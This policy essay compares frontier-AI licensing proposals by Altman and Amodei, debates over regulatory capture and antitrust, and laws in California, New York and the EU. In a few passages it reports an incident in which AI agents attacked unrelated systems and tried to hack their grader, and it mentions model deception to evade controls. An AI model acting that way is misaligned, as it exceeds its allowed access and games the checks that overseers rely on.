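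By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. OpenAI was much larger by then, so if licences were a reliable way to shut out rivals, it had more to gain from them than in 2023. But a new administration disliked AI regulation, and an approval requirement would have slowed OpenAI's own releases. The reversal is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI never wanted a barrier to entry.

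OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In July Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans of three company heads. Altman now proposed an American-led forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded, federally supervised standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Its voluntary reviews might later become a condition of entering the market. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model.

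Unusually, the forum in Altman's version would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage, so countries that wanted the models would have to follow its standards. The companies that own the models would therefore supply the means of enforcement, and a regulator that depends on a few companies for its power may find it hard to punish them.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei took longer than Altman to support government approval. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but Amodei thought it was too early for compulsory tests because nobody knew which ones would matter. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that a company with a fixed list of requirements may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little, and then discover that some of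 the biggest risks weren't on the list.

Amodei changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed in 2026 that frontier AI could endanger banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June, he argues that governments should now treat frontier models as they treat aircraft, requiring technical tests and having the power to stop or reverse a release. He would limit that power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

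In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating the pace of development among companies in democracies, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. According to the summary in LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the proposed deal with China would include tests before release and a limit on AI that automates AI development.

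Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out five principles for legislation. He still opposed a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. The table combines the main duties from the three essays.

| Duty | First proposed | Whom it would bind | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests for the most serious risks | June | Developers of models above a compute threshold | A public agency or licensed private testers run the tests; the government can block release |
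| Protect model weights and report serious incidents | June | Developers of advanced models | The developer acts under a legal standard |
| Admit evaluators with the access of an employee | September | Every frontier company | The evaluators inspect and report |
| Assess risks when training or internal use begins | November | Every frontier company | The company makes the assessment |
| Wait 60–90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones | November | Developers of such models | The law sets the first period; an agency can lengthen it |
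| Match stronger capabilities with stronger safeguards | November | Developers whose models reach set levels of capability | An agency can block training or release |

The June proposal would let the government block a release, while the November proposals would also let it stop a developer from training a model or using one internally. In *AI*, a newsletter essay on the plan, Parekh (2026) calls this power close to a "license to train" and considers it the plan's most far-reaching idea. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October set a narrower condition for blocking a model, which had to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*).

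Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh observes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement. OpenAI had been the first company to ask for licences, but by the end of 2026 it was asking for shared limits without saying who should impose them.

### Slowing down together and antitrust law

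Amodei conceded in September that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three car makers agreed to delay better engines, a court would probably treat them as a cartel, and an agreement to delay better AI models looks similar.

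Safety might not be a good defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception.

It is less clear how a court would treat a temporary pause with outside verification, and that uncertainty may prevent one. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. Even if the company means it, its lawyers might say it can't call its rivals to arrange a pause. An earlier Lawfare article argues that fear of prosecution discourages even far more ordinary cooperation on safety, and reports that Anthropic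 had asked for clearer rules.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A broad exemption does warrant suspicion. Executives who may lawfully meet to discuss the speed of research could also discuss prices, salaries and customers, and so profit from the exemption even if nobody slowed down. A joint slowdown could itself be profitable, because each company would spend less on a race that none of them expected to win.

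But a company can ask for a slower pace without asking for permission to collude. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court set out in 1961, rivals may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. If Congress then ordered every frontier developer to wait 60 days, each would have to comply without any agreement among them. Most of Amodei's November principles work this way. An antitrust exemption is mainly useful if Congress doesn't act, or for exchanging technical information about dangerous behaviour, and in neither case do companies need to discuss prices.

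### The charge of capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The following August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences (Fortune, 2026). The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists. In his version the Baptists sincerely fear AI, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a government-approved cartel. Andreessen invests in start-ups, so he also had a stake in the argument.

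The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger to drug companies designing an approval process for generic medicines so expensive that no generic reaches the market. It treats Amodei's proposal for a power to block models as a restriction on open-source AI. The June essay never mentions open-source models, but the concern is reasonable. A government can reverse the release of a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore have grounds to demand more evidence from a developer that publishes its weights.

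The case for suspicion holds even if everyone is honest about safety. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that approval would require. Anthropic has also voluntarily adopted some of Amodei's principles. If Congress made them compulsory, Anthropic's costs would rise less than those of a rival that had done nothing, and Salop and Scheffman expect a dominant firm to profit from regulation in that situation. Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's June proposals on testing and job losses, so the company would be using money from AI to influence how it is regulated.

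A regulator would then need the companies' help because they know more about the technology, as Thomas Metcalf argues in a 2025 *AI and Society* article on the capture of AI safety rules. This dependence seems especially serious for loss of control, one of Amodei's four risks. Tests for it are new, and many of the people who understand them have worked for or with frontier developers. An agency that hired these people would be competent, but it might share the developers' assumptions about which models are safe.

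In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and wants regulation to change the incentives. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to set the pace, and that it was preparing to sell shares while describing a $30 trillion market to investors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. He also rejects the comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks listen to their supervisors under threat of government punishment, and Anthropic's invited evaluators had no such power behind them.

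Sacks and Karpf both accuse Amodei of serving Anthropic's interests. Sacks predicts a strict approval system that will reduce the number of companies entering the market, while Karpf worries more about a weak system that makes Anthropic look responsible while it carries on much as before. A count of new frontier developers could reveal the first kind of harm but not the second. Detecting the second would require finding out whether evaluators ever made a company do something expensive that it had not already planned.

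### Replies to the critics

Amodei answered the free-market critics on X in August. He said that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down and ends in capture, while people elsewhere think it restrains corporate power and helps ordinary people. He thought both views were too simple because the effects of regulation depend on what it contains. According to Fortune, he added that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

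Lawfare likewise reports that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier. An exemption would help a start-up that adapts existing models. It would be less helpful to a company with $5 billion and a plan to overtake Anthropic, because that company would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

Amodei also warns of corporate power himself. His June essay cites the East India Company and America's Gilded Age as cases in which companies captured the state or behaved like one, and concludes that neither companies nor governments can safely be trusted with AI alone. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. He and Karpf agree on this, and the November plan partly answers Karpf's criticism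 by asking for compulsory evaluators and government power to stop a training run.

Two other parts of the November essay suggest that Amodei is not looking for a comfortable regulator. A company with that aim would normally want one federal rule to replace the laws of fifty states, and would want compliance to protect it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei rejecting both. He wants federal law to be "primarily" a minimum that states can exceed, and wants developers to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed every regulation. Fifty sets of rules may still favour large companies, which can follow them more easily than small ones can, but unlimited lawsuits are a greater threat to a company worth over a trillion dollars than to one with little money to take.

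The argument for outside testing also does not depend on trusting Amodei. A company that releases a dangerous model earns the revenue, while strangers may suffer most of the damage, as could have happened to the owners of the systems that OpenAI's agents attacked. The company's own testers know that a bad result will delay the product and that a rival may release a similar one next week, so they have more reason than an outside tester to stop looking for problems. Courts can make the company pay for damage afterwards, but no company would have enough money to compensate the victims of an epidemic.

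Lifland (2026) supports the main testing duties in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, although he thinks Amodei's plan is far too weak. Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. He expects many problems with letting the government block models, but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. It is hard to call him a bootlegger, because he does not profit from Anthropic's success.

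### What Anthropic gives up

Anthropic's motive is harder to judge than its opponents or supporters suggest. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so he probably didn't invent the concern to create a barrier to entry. But people can sincerely hold a belief and also notice when it becomes profitable. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, finds that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

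Anthropic's voluntary measures were a small sacrifice. The company said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude come between runaway self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. The six waits would then add only 12 weeks.

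Lifland's model also suggests that Anthropic sacrificed little. He estimates that keeping to the 14-day wait throughout would delay the point at which AI could fully automate AI research by a median of about two weeks. Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These estimates are very uncertain, but nobody has offered a reason to think the sacrifice was much larger.

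Investors didn't seem worried either. In an earlier post, Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day Amodei published the plan. Investors may have welcomed a barrier to entry, or thought Congress would never pass the plan. The stock is volatile and could also have risen for other reasons, so the price is weak evidence of what the law would do.

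### The wait and the leader's advantage

Amodei's waiting period seems likely to help the companies just behind the leader, if legislators draft it the right way. If the leading developer finishes a much stronger model 120 days before its closest rival finishes an equally good one, the leader has 120 days in which only it can use such a model for research. A 75-day wait would shorten that to 45 days.

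This calculation assumes that the rival doesn't have to wait as well. Amodei would apply the rule to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so whether the rival waits depends on which model its own is compared with. If the comparison is with the best model anyone has already trained, the rival's model is only equal to it and the rival can use it immediately. If the comparison is with the same developer's previous model, the rival must also wait 75 days, and the leader regains its full advantage of 120 days. Anthropic's voluntary version covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", which sounds more like a comparison with the whole industry.

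In either case, the leader could still sell the new model during the wait and continue its research with older models. Lifland estimates that a legally required wait of 60–90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. He supports the rule but wants a longer wait. The main risk to competition is that an agency with discretion to extend the wait might treat two companies differently.

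In September, according to Parekh, Amodei considered two ways to slow frontier AI development. The government could limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, or it could block models that became too capable without better safety and security. By November he preferred the second, because it rewards companies for making models safer.

That is a sensible reason, but the choice between a compute limit and a capability threshold also affects who can catch up. A cap on the compute each company may use for this research restricts only the largest developers, and smaller ones can grow until they reach it. A capability threshold restricts any company that reaches it without adequate safeguards. Developers with large safety teams are more likely to have those safeguards, so the threshold favours them over a newcomer with good engineers but few safety researchers. That advantage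 may be justified if the safeguards are necessary. Lifland still prefers compute limits because he doubts that anyone can yet judge reliably whether a very capable model is safe.

### Approval for those who come later

If the threshold stayed fixed, approval would add a larger percentage to the training costs of developers who arrived later. Suppose the threshold is the amount of compute that costs $200 million today, and testing costs $20 million, or 10% extra. If the price of compute halves every two years, the same training run will cost $50 million in four years, and testing will add 40% if it still costs $20 million.

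By that time the model would also be far from the frontier. The first companies to cross the threshold would have earned money from their models for four years, while a newcomer would have to pay for approval before it had sold anything. Delay can cost even more than the tests. A three-month review would cost a start-up that spends $30 million a month another $90 million, while an established developer could keep selling its previous model. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about falling training costs therefore matters more each year that legislators leave the threshold unchanged.

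Testing may get cheaper. Amodei would allow licensed private testers to compete for the work, and the first few developers would pay for much of the trial and error. Legislators could also raise the compute threshold as the frontier advances, so that only the strongest new models need approval. But they would have to keep raising it, and the companies that had already passed would have little reason to ask them to.

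Drug regulation offers another solution. Since 1984, American makers of generic medicines have not had to repeat the original clinical trials. They show that their product delivers the same active ingredient in the same way, and rely on the first company's evidence. A model no more capable than one the government has already approved could have a shorter route too. Its developer would still have to prove that its safeguards worked, since two equally capable models may differ greatly in how easily a user can get them to help with a weapon. But the developer could skip many of the expensive tests of what the model can do. This would answer much of the Washington Examiner's criticism without abolishing approval.

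The grounds for refusal matter as much as the cost. Amodei's agency could block a model because it was dangerous but, unlike the airline board, could not block one because existing companies already met the demand. An incumbent that wanted to keep a rival out would therefore have to argue that the rival's model was unsafe, which is harder than arguing that the market is full, but still possible. Lifland expects contested judgement calls whatever procedure Congress writes, because the science of risk assessment is still poor, and large developers can afford more experts to contest them.

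Amodei's proposal also gives established companies less protection than the airline law, which granted existing airlines their certificates automatically. He would let the government reverse a release as well as prevent one, so coming first would not protect an older model. It is uncertain whether an agency would withdraw a model that millions of businesses used every day.

Aviation safety, his own example, also shows that an approval system can be too lenient with a large company. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed both Boeing's design and the regulator's weak oversight. This failure did not depend on keeping new aircraft makers out of the market. An AI agency that relied on developers to test themselves could fail in the same way.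 That is a reason to give embedded evaluators their own legal powers and to have someone other than the developer choose and pay them.

Congress had enacted none of these duties by early December 2026. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November plan had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats were about to take control of both houses, and Stanton expected them to be more interested in AI legislation than the Republicans had been, though the White House might still oppose them.

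## Laws in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models. These laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They don't require the kind of licence Altman proposed in 2023. Companies lobbied over all of them, and the successive drafts show roughly what the lobbying achieved.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

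In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak. Assuming training reaches 40% of that rate and a chip rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 290 days and cost about $140 million.

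According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill required developers to write safety protocols and be able to shut the whole system down before they began training. They also had to hire an outside auditor, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. Data centre owners also had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

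OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill. Many open-source developers feared that whoever published a model's weights would be held responsible for what other people did with them. Anthropic asked for changes and got several of them, including limits on the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which is unusual for a state bill, as Pho recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

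Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. But a year later he signed a law that is easier on small companies. A start-up with little revenue that spent $140 million on a training run would have faced every duty in SB 1047 but escapes most of those in the later law. The companies' complaints about cost and liability therefore explain the later law better than the veto message does.

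### What SB 53 lost on the way

The later law, SB 53, was also Wiener's and has applied since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the training-cost test. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, counting its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

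Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, listing details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries about models they use internally.

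The company writes the framework, and the law sets no minimum standard of safety. The state can fine a company for breaking its own promises, so vague promises carry less risk than precise ones. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, points out that California makes developers disclose this information to the public, whereas the EU requires disclosure to regulators. Outsiders can therefore at least compare companies' promises in California.

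An earlier draft was stricter. The Assembly committee lists the changes that legislators made to answer the bill's opponents:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They made risk assessments of internally used models confidential.
- They took away the attorney general's power to update who is covered, leaving a state department to send the legislature recommendations.
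- They removed contractors, who include many outside testers, from the whistleblower protections.
- They stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

The list doesn't say which company asked for what. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI got a small part of this, because the state may accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

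Anthropic was the only leading developer on the committee's list of supporters. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and would create a level playing field. As with Amodei's later proposals, the law would therefore raise Anthropic's costs less than those of a rival that had adopted fewer of these practices. But the main duties don't apply to a rival until it has $500 million in revenue, so the law is a poor way to keep out start-ups. Anthropic's letter also praised the exemption for smaller companies.

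A letter from three trade groups looks more like an attempt to burden newcomers. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, complained that the bill focused on large developers. They wanted it to cover any developer whose models were dangerous enough. If the legislature had agreed, small developers with such models would have had to meet the same requirements as Google.

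The groups had a respectable argument, since Newsom's own expert group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with influential models. The groups' letter also asked for milder penalties and 60 days to correct mistakes, so they may simply have disliked the bill and used whatever objections they could find. The industry got its own duties reduced but failed to extend them to smaller rivals, because the legislature kept the revenue threshold. If this is regulatory capture, it worked by weakening a rule rather than by raising a barrier to entry.

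SB 53 also requires a plan by January 2027 for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give academic researchers and others more access to compute. If the state ever pays for the cluster, this part of the law would make the scarce resource easier to get.

### An incident below the threshold

The law was first seriously tested when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, the incident that alarmed Amodei. State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho.

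That could happen because of how the law defines a reportable incident. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that break into another company's computers and do little damage can fall outside all four. Narrowing some categories to incidents that cause actual harm was another concession to opponents, so lobbying may have helped keep the incident out of the law. Wiener says Newsom should have signed the original bill.

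The attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated anyway and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He and a state senator have since introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, CBS News reported in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

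How strict SB 53 becomes will depend partly on officials. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists some of the choices still open, including which companies the law should cover and how much detail their frameworks need. One contributor to the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped to lead Newsom's expert group and now works at Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. These moves don't prove capture, but they suggest that the people who design, enforce and comply with these rules come from one small group, which is the dependence on industry expertise that Metcalf warned about.

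### New York adopts California's text

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. According to Mondaq, a frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, but the bill also covered smaller models that cost only $5 million if developers trained them on a frontier model's output to match its abilities. Developers could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences.

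Technology companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, fought New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic took no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark said the bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it, an agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed that month. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of "broad compliance obligations" that were not specific enough. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the changes she signed in March 2026 replaced much of the act with California's wording.

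The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds and has no ban on risky releases. The maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. They must also describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, whereas in California a large developer must describe how it "approaches" them. New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules, including new reporting duties. California's legislature had decided against giving its attorney general even the narrower power to update definitions.

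One clause in the New York law resembles a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the act provides no test of safety or public need for rejecting a developer. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement is much closer to registering a company than to the airline certificates of 1938, although a later legislature could add conditions to the existing filing system.

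The fee could matter more to competition. Suppose the office costs $8 million a year and eight developers are large enough to owe the fee (invented numbers). If they pay equal shares, each owes $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the smaller company owes far less than $1 million. The act requires only that the shares be "pro rata", so the department can decide how to divide the cost.

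Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three could lose their force if Congress overrides state AI laws.

### The EU's general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 began as a proposal to regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

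The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By the same arithmetic as before, a training run of that size costs about $14 million. The act sets no minimum revenue, so its heavier duties can apply to a young company that California would leave alone. The regulator may also consider other evidence, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

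In 2022 OpenAI argued to European officials that a general-purpose model should not count as high-risk merely because somebody might use it for a high-risk purpose. The final act took roughly that approach. Late in 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for these models with codes of conduct. Mistral, a young French developer, had lobbied against binding rules, which it thought would favour larger American companies. It got only part of what it wanted. The duties remained, but the most demanding ones apply to the models with the most training compute.

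Open-source groups did better. Hugging Face, GitHub and others asked for special treatment, and the act exempts developers of open-weight models from much of the required documentation unless their models pose systemic risk.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Outside experts wrote it, consulting hundreds of organisations and holding separate workshops with model developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. Meta must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

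The table sets the main texts side by side.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Time to report an incident | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost; 30% if repeated | Vetoed 2024 |
| SB 53 | Developers over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
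| RAISE, June 2025 | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | 72 hours | $10 million; $30 million if repeated | Replaced |
| RAISE, amended | As SB 53 | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million if repeated | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models presumed risky at 10^25 operations | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

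In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to delay the act by two years. Cooley, a law firm, notes that member states also had concerns and that the technical standards that companies needed for compliance weren't ready. The Commission proposed a package of changes in November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the package became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

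Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that those duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. But the package did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk, according to the National Law Review. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, warned its members not to mistake the package for a general slowdown, because on 2 August the EU's AI Office gained its full powers to investigate and punish. The package mostly gave relief to businesses that sell or use AI for particular purposes rather than to frontier developers.

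The package also extended some of the help for small businesses to companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. These companies get simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines. The package gave the AI Office exclusive authority over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, while a smaller company that builds on somebody else's model may have to deal with national regulators. This could favour large developers because a single regulator is usually more convenient, although the AI Office can inspect a company's premises and recover its costs from companies that break the law.

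### What three firms would pay

Official estimates of compliance costs are old and cover only part of the EU law. In 2021 the Commission's impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification, or about 5–9% of the system's price in total. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up. These figures predate the duties for general-purpose models, so they don't measure what OpenAI or Mistral pays.

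The cost of complying with the American laws has to be estimated from what they require. Suppose that writing the framework, assessing risks and reporting to the states takes 20 people who cost $500,000 each a year, or $10 million in total. That is 0.05% of the revenue of a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. Such a developer probably employs these people already, so the laws would add even less. The fines are also small, since $1 million equals about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for the developer with $20 billion, which is enough to change what its directors do.

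A second company has $450 million in revenue and is about to train its first model using more than 10^26 operations. In California and New York it has to publish the short report and disclose serious incidents. The fines in SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) apply only to large frontier developers, as do New York's main fines. The company takes on the full duties after a year in which its revenue exceeds $500 million. If it needs all 20 people, they will cost up to 2% of its revenue. A company that can afford a $140 million training run would notice this cost but is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid it.

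In Europe, the heavier duties have applied to this company since it crossed 10^25 operations, regardless of its revenue. It had to notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. For an entrant of this size, the EU law is a larger obstacle than either American law.

The third company has 12 employees and €2 million in revenue, and adapts an open-weight model to sort job applications. It isn't a frontier developer in New York, even if someone else used more than 10^26 operations to train the original model. The act counts that original training when it defines a frontier model, but a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing power. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the model's new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

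Yet this tiny company could have the heaviest burden of the three. Sorting job applicants is a high-risk use in the EU, so from December 2027 the company may need a quality management system. At the low end of the 2021 estimate, setting one up would cost almost 10% of its annual revenue, though the act lets small companies use simpler systems. The cost comes from the rules on uses of AI, which have little to do with frontier developers or their lobbying for licences.

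### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers as organisations instead of to particular models or uses. To show the trouble with regulating uses, they cite a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI involved in "consequential" decisions. An employer who posted a job on social media might have had to write one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

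Their objection to regulating models begins with OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, around the time of Newsom's veto. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, so its performance depended partly on how much compute it used after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a rule based on that threshold would have missed it.

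Training compute is also hard to count. Developers use models to generate training data, and a legislature must decide whether to include the compute for that. Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy, so some compute could be counted twice. If a developer uses a covered model to find a much more efficient design, a new model trained with that design may be more capable but fall below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

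Ball and Ramakrishnan see problems with what seems like the obvious alternative, measuring dangerous abilities directly. They say that researchers still disagree about how to measure them, and that a law which applied only once a developer found such an ability would reward developers for not looking.

They also argue that many risks come from the organisation. A company might let a spy steal a powerful algorithm, fail to notice a disloyal employee, or run hundreds of small models together to do what one large model does. They compare AI developers to banks, whose safe products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. It makes sense to approve medicines one at a time because a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

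Their sample law would cover any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. Such a company could have to report on its new capabilities and precautions at regular intervals, so nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one. The proposal leaves open how strict the duties should be, from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

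SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act partly follow this approach. Model size still determines which companies are covered, but revenue determines which of them have the main duties, many of which concern how the company runs itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept such mixtures as a sensible intermediate step.

### Old thresholds and growing companies

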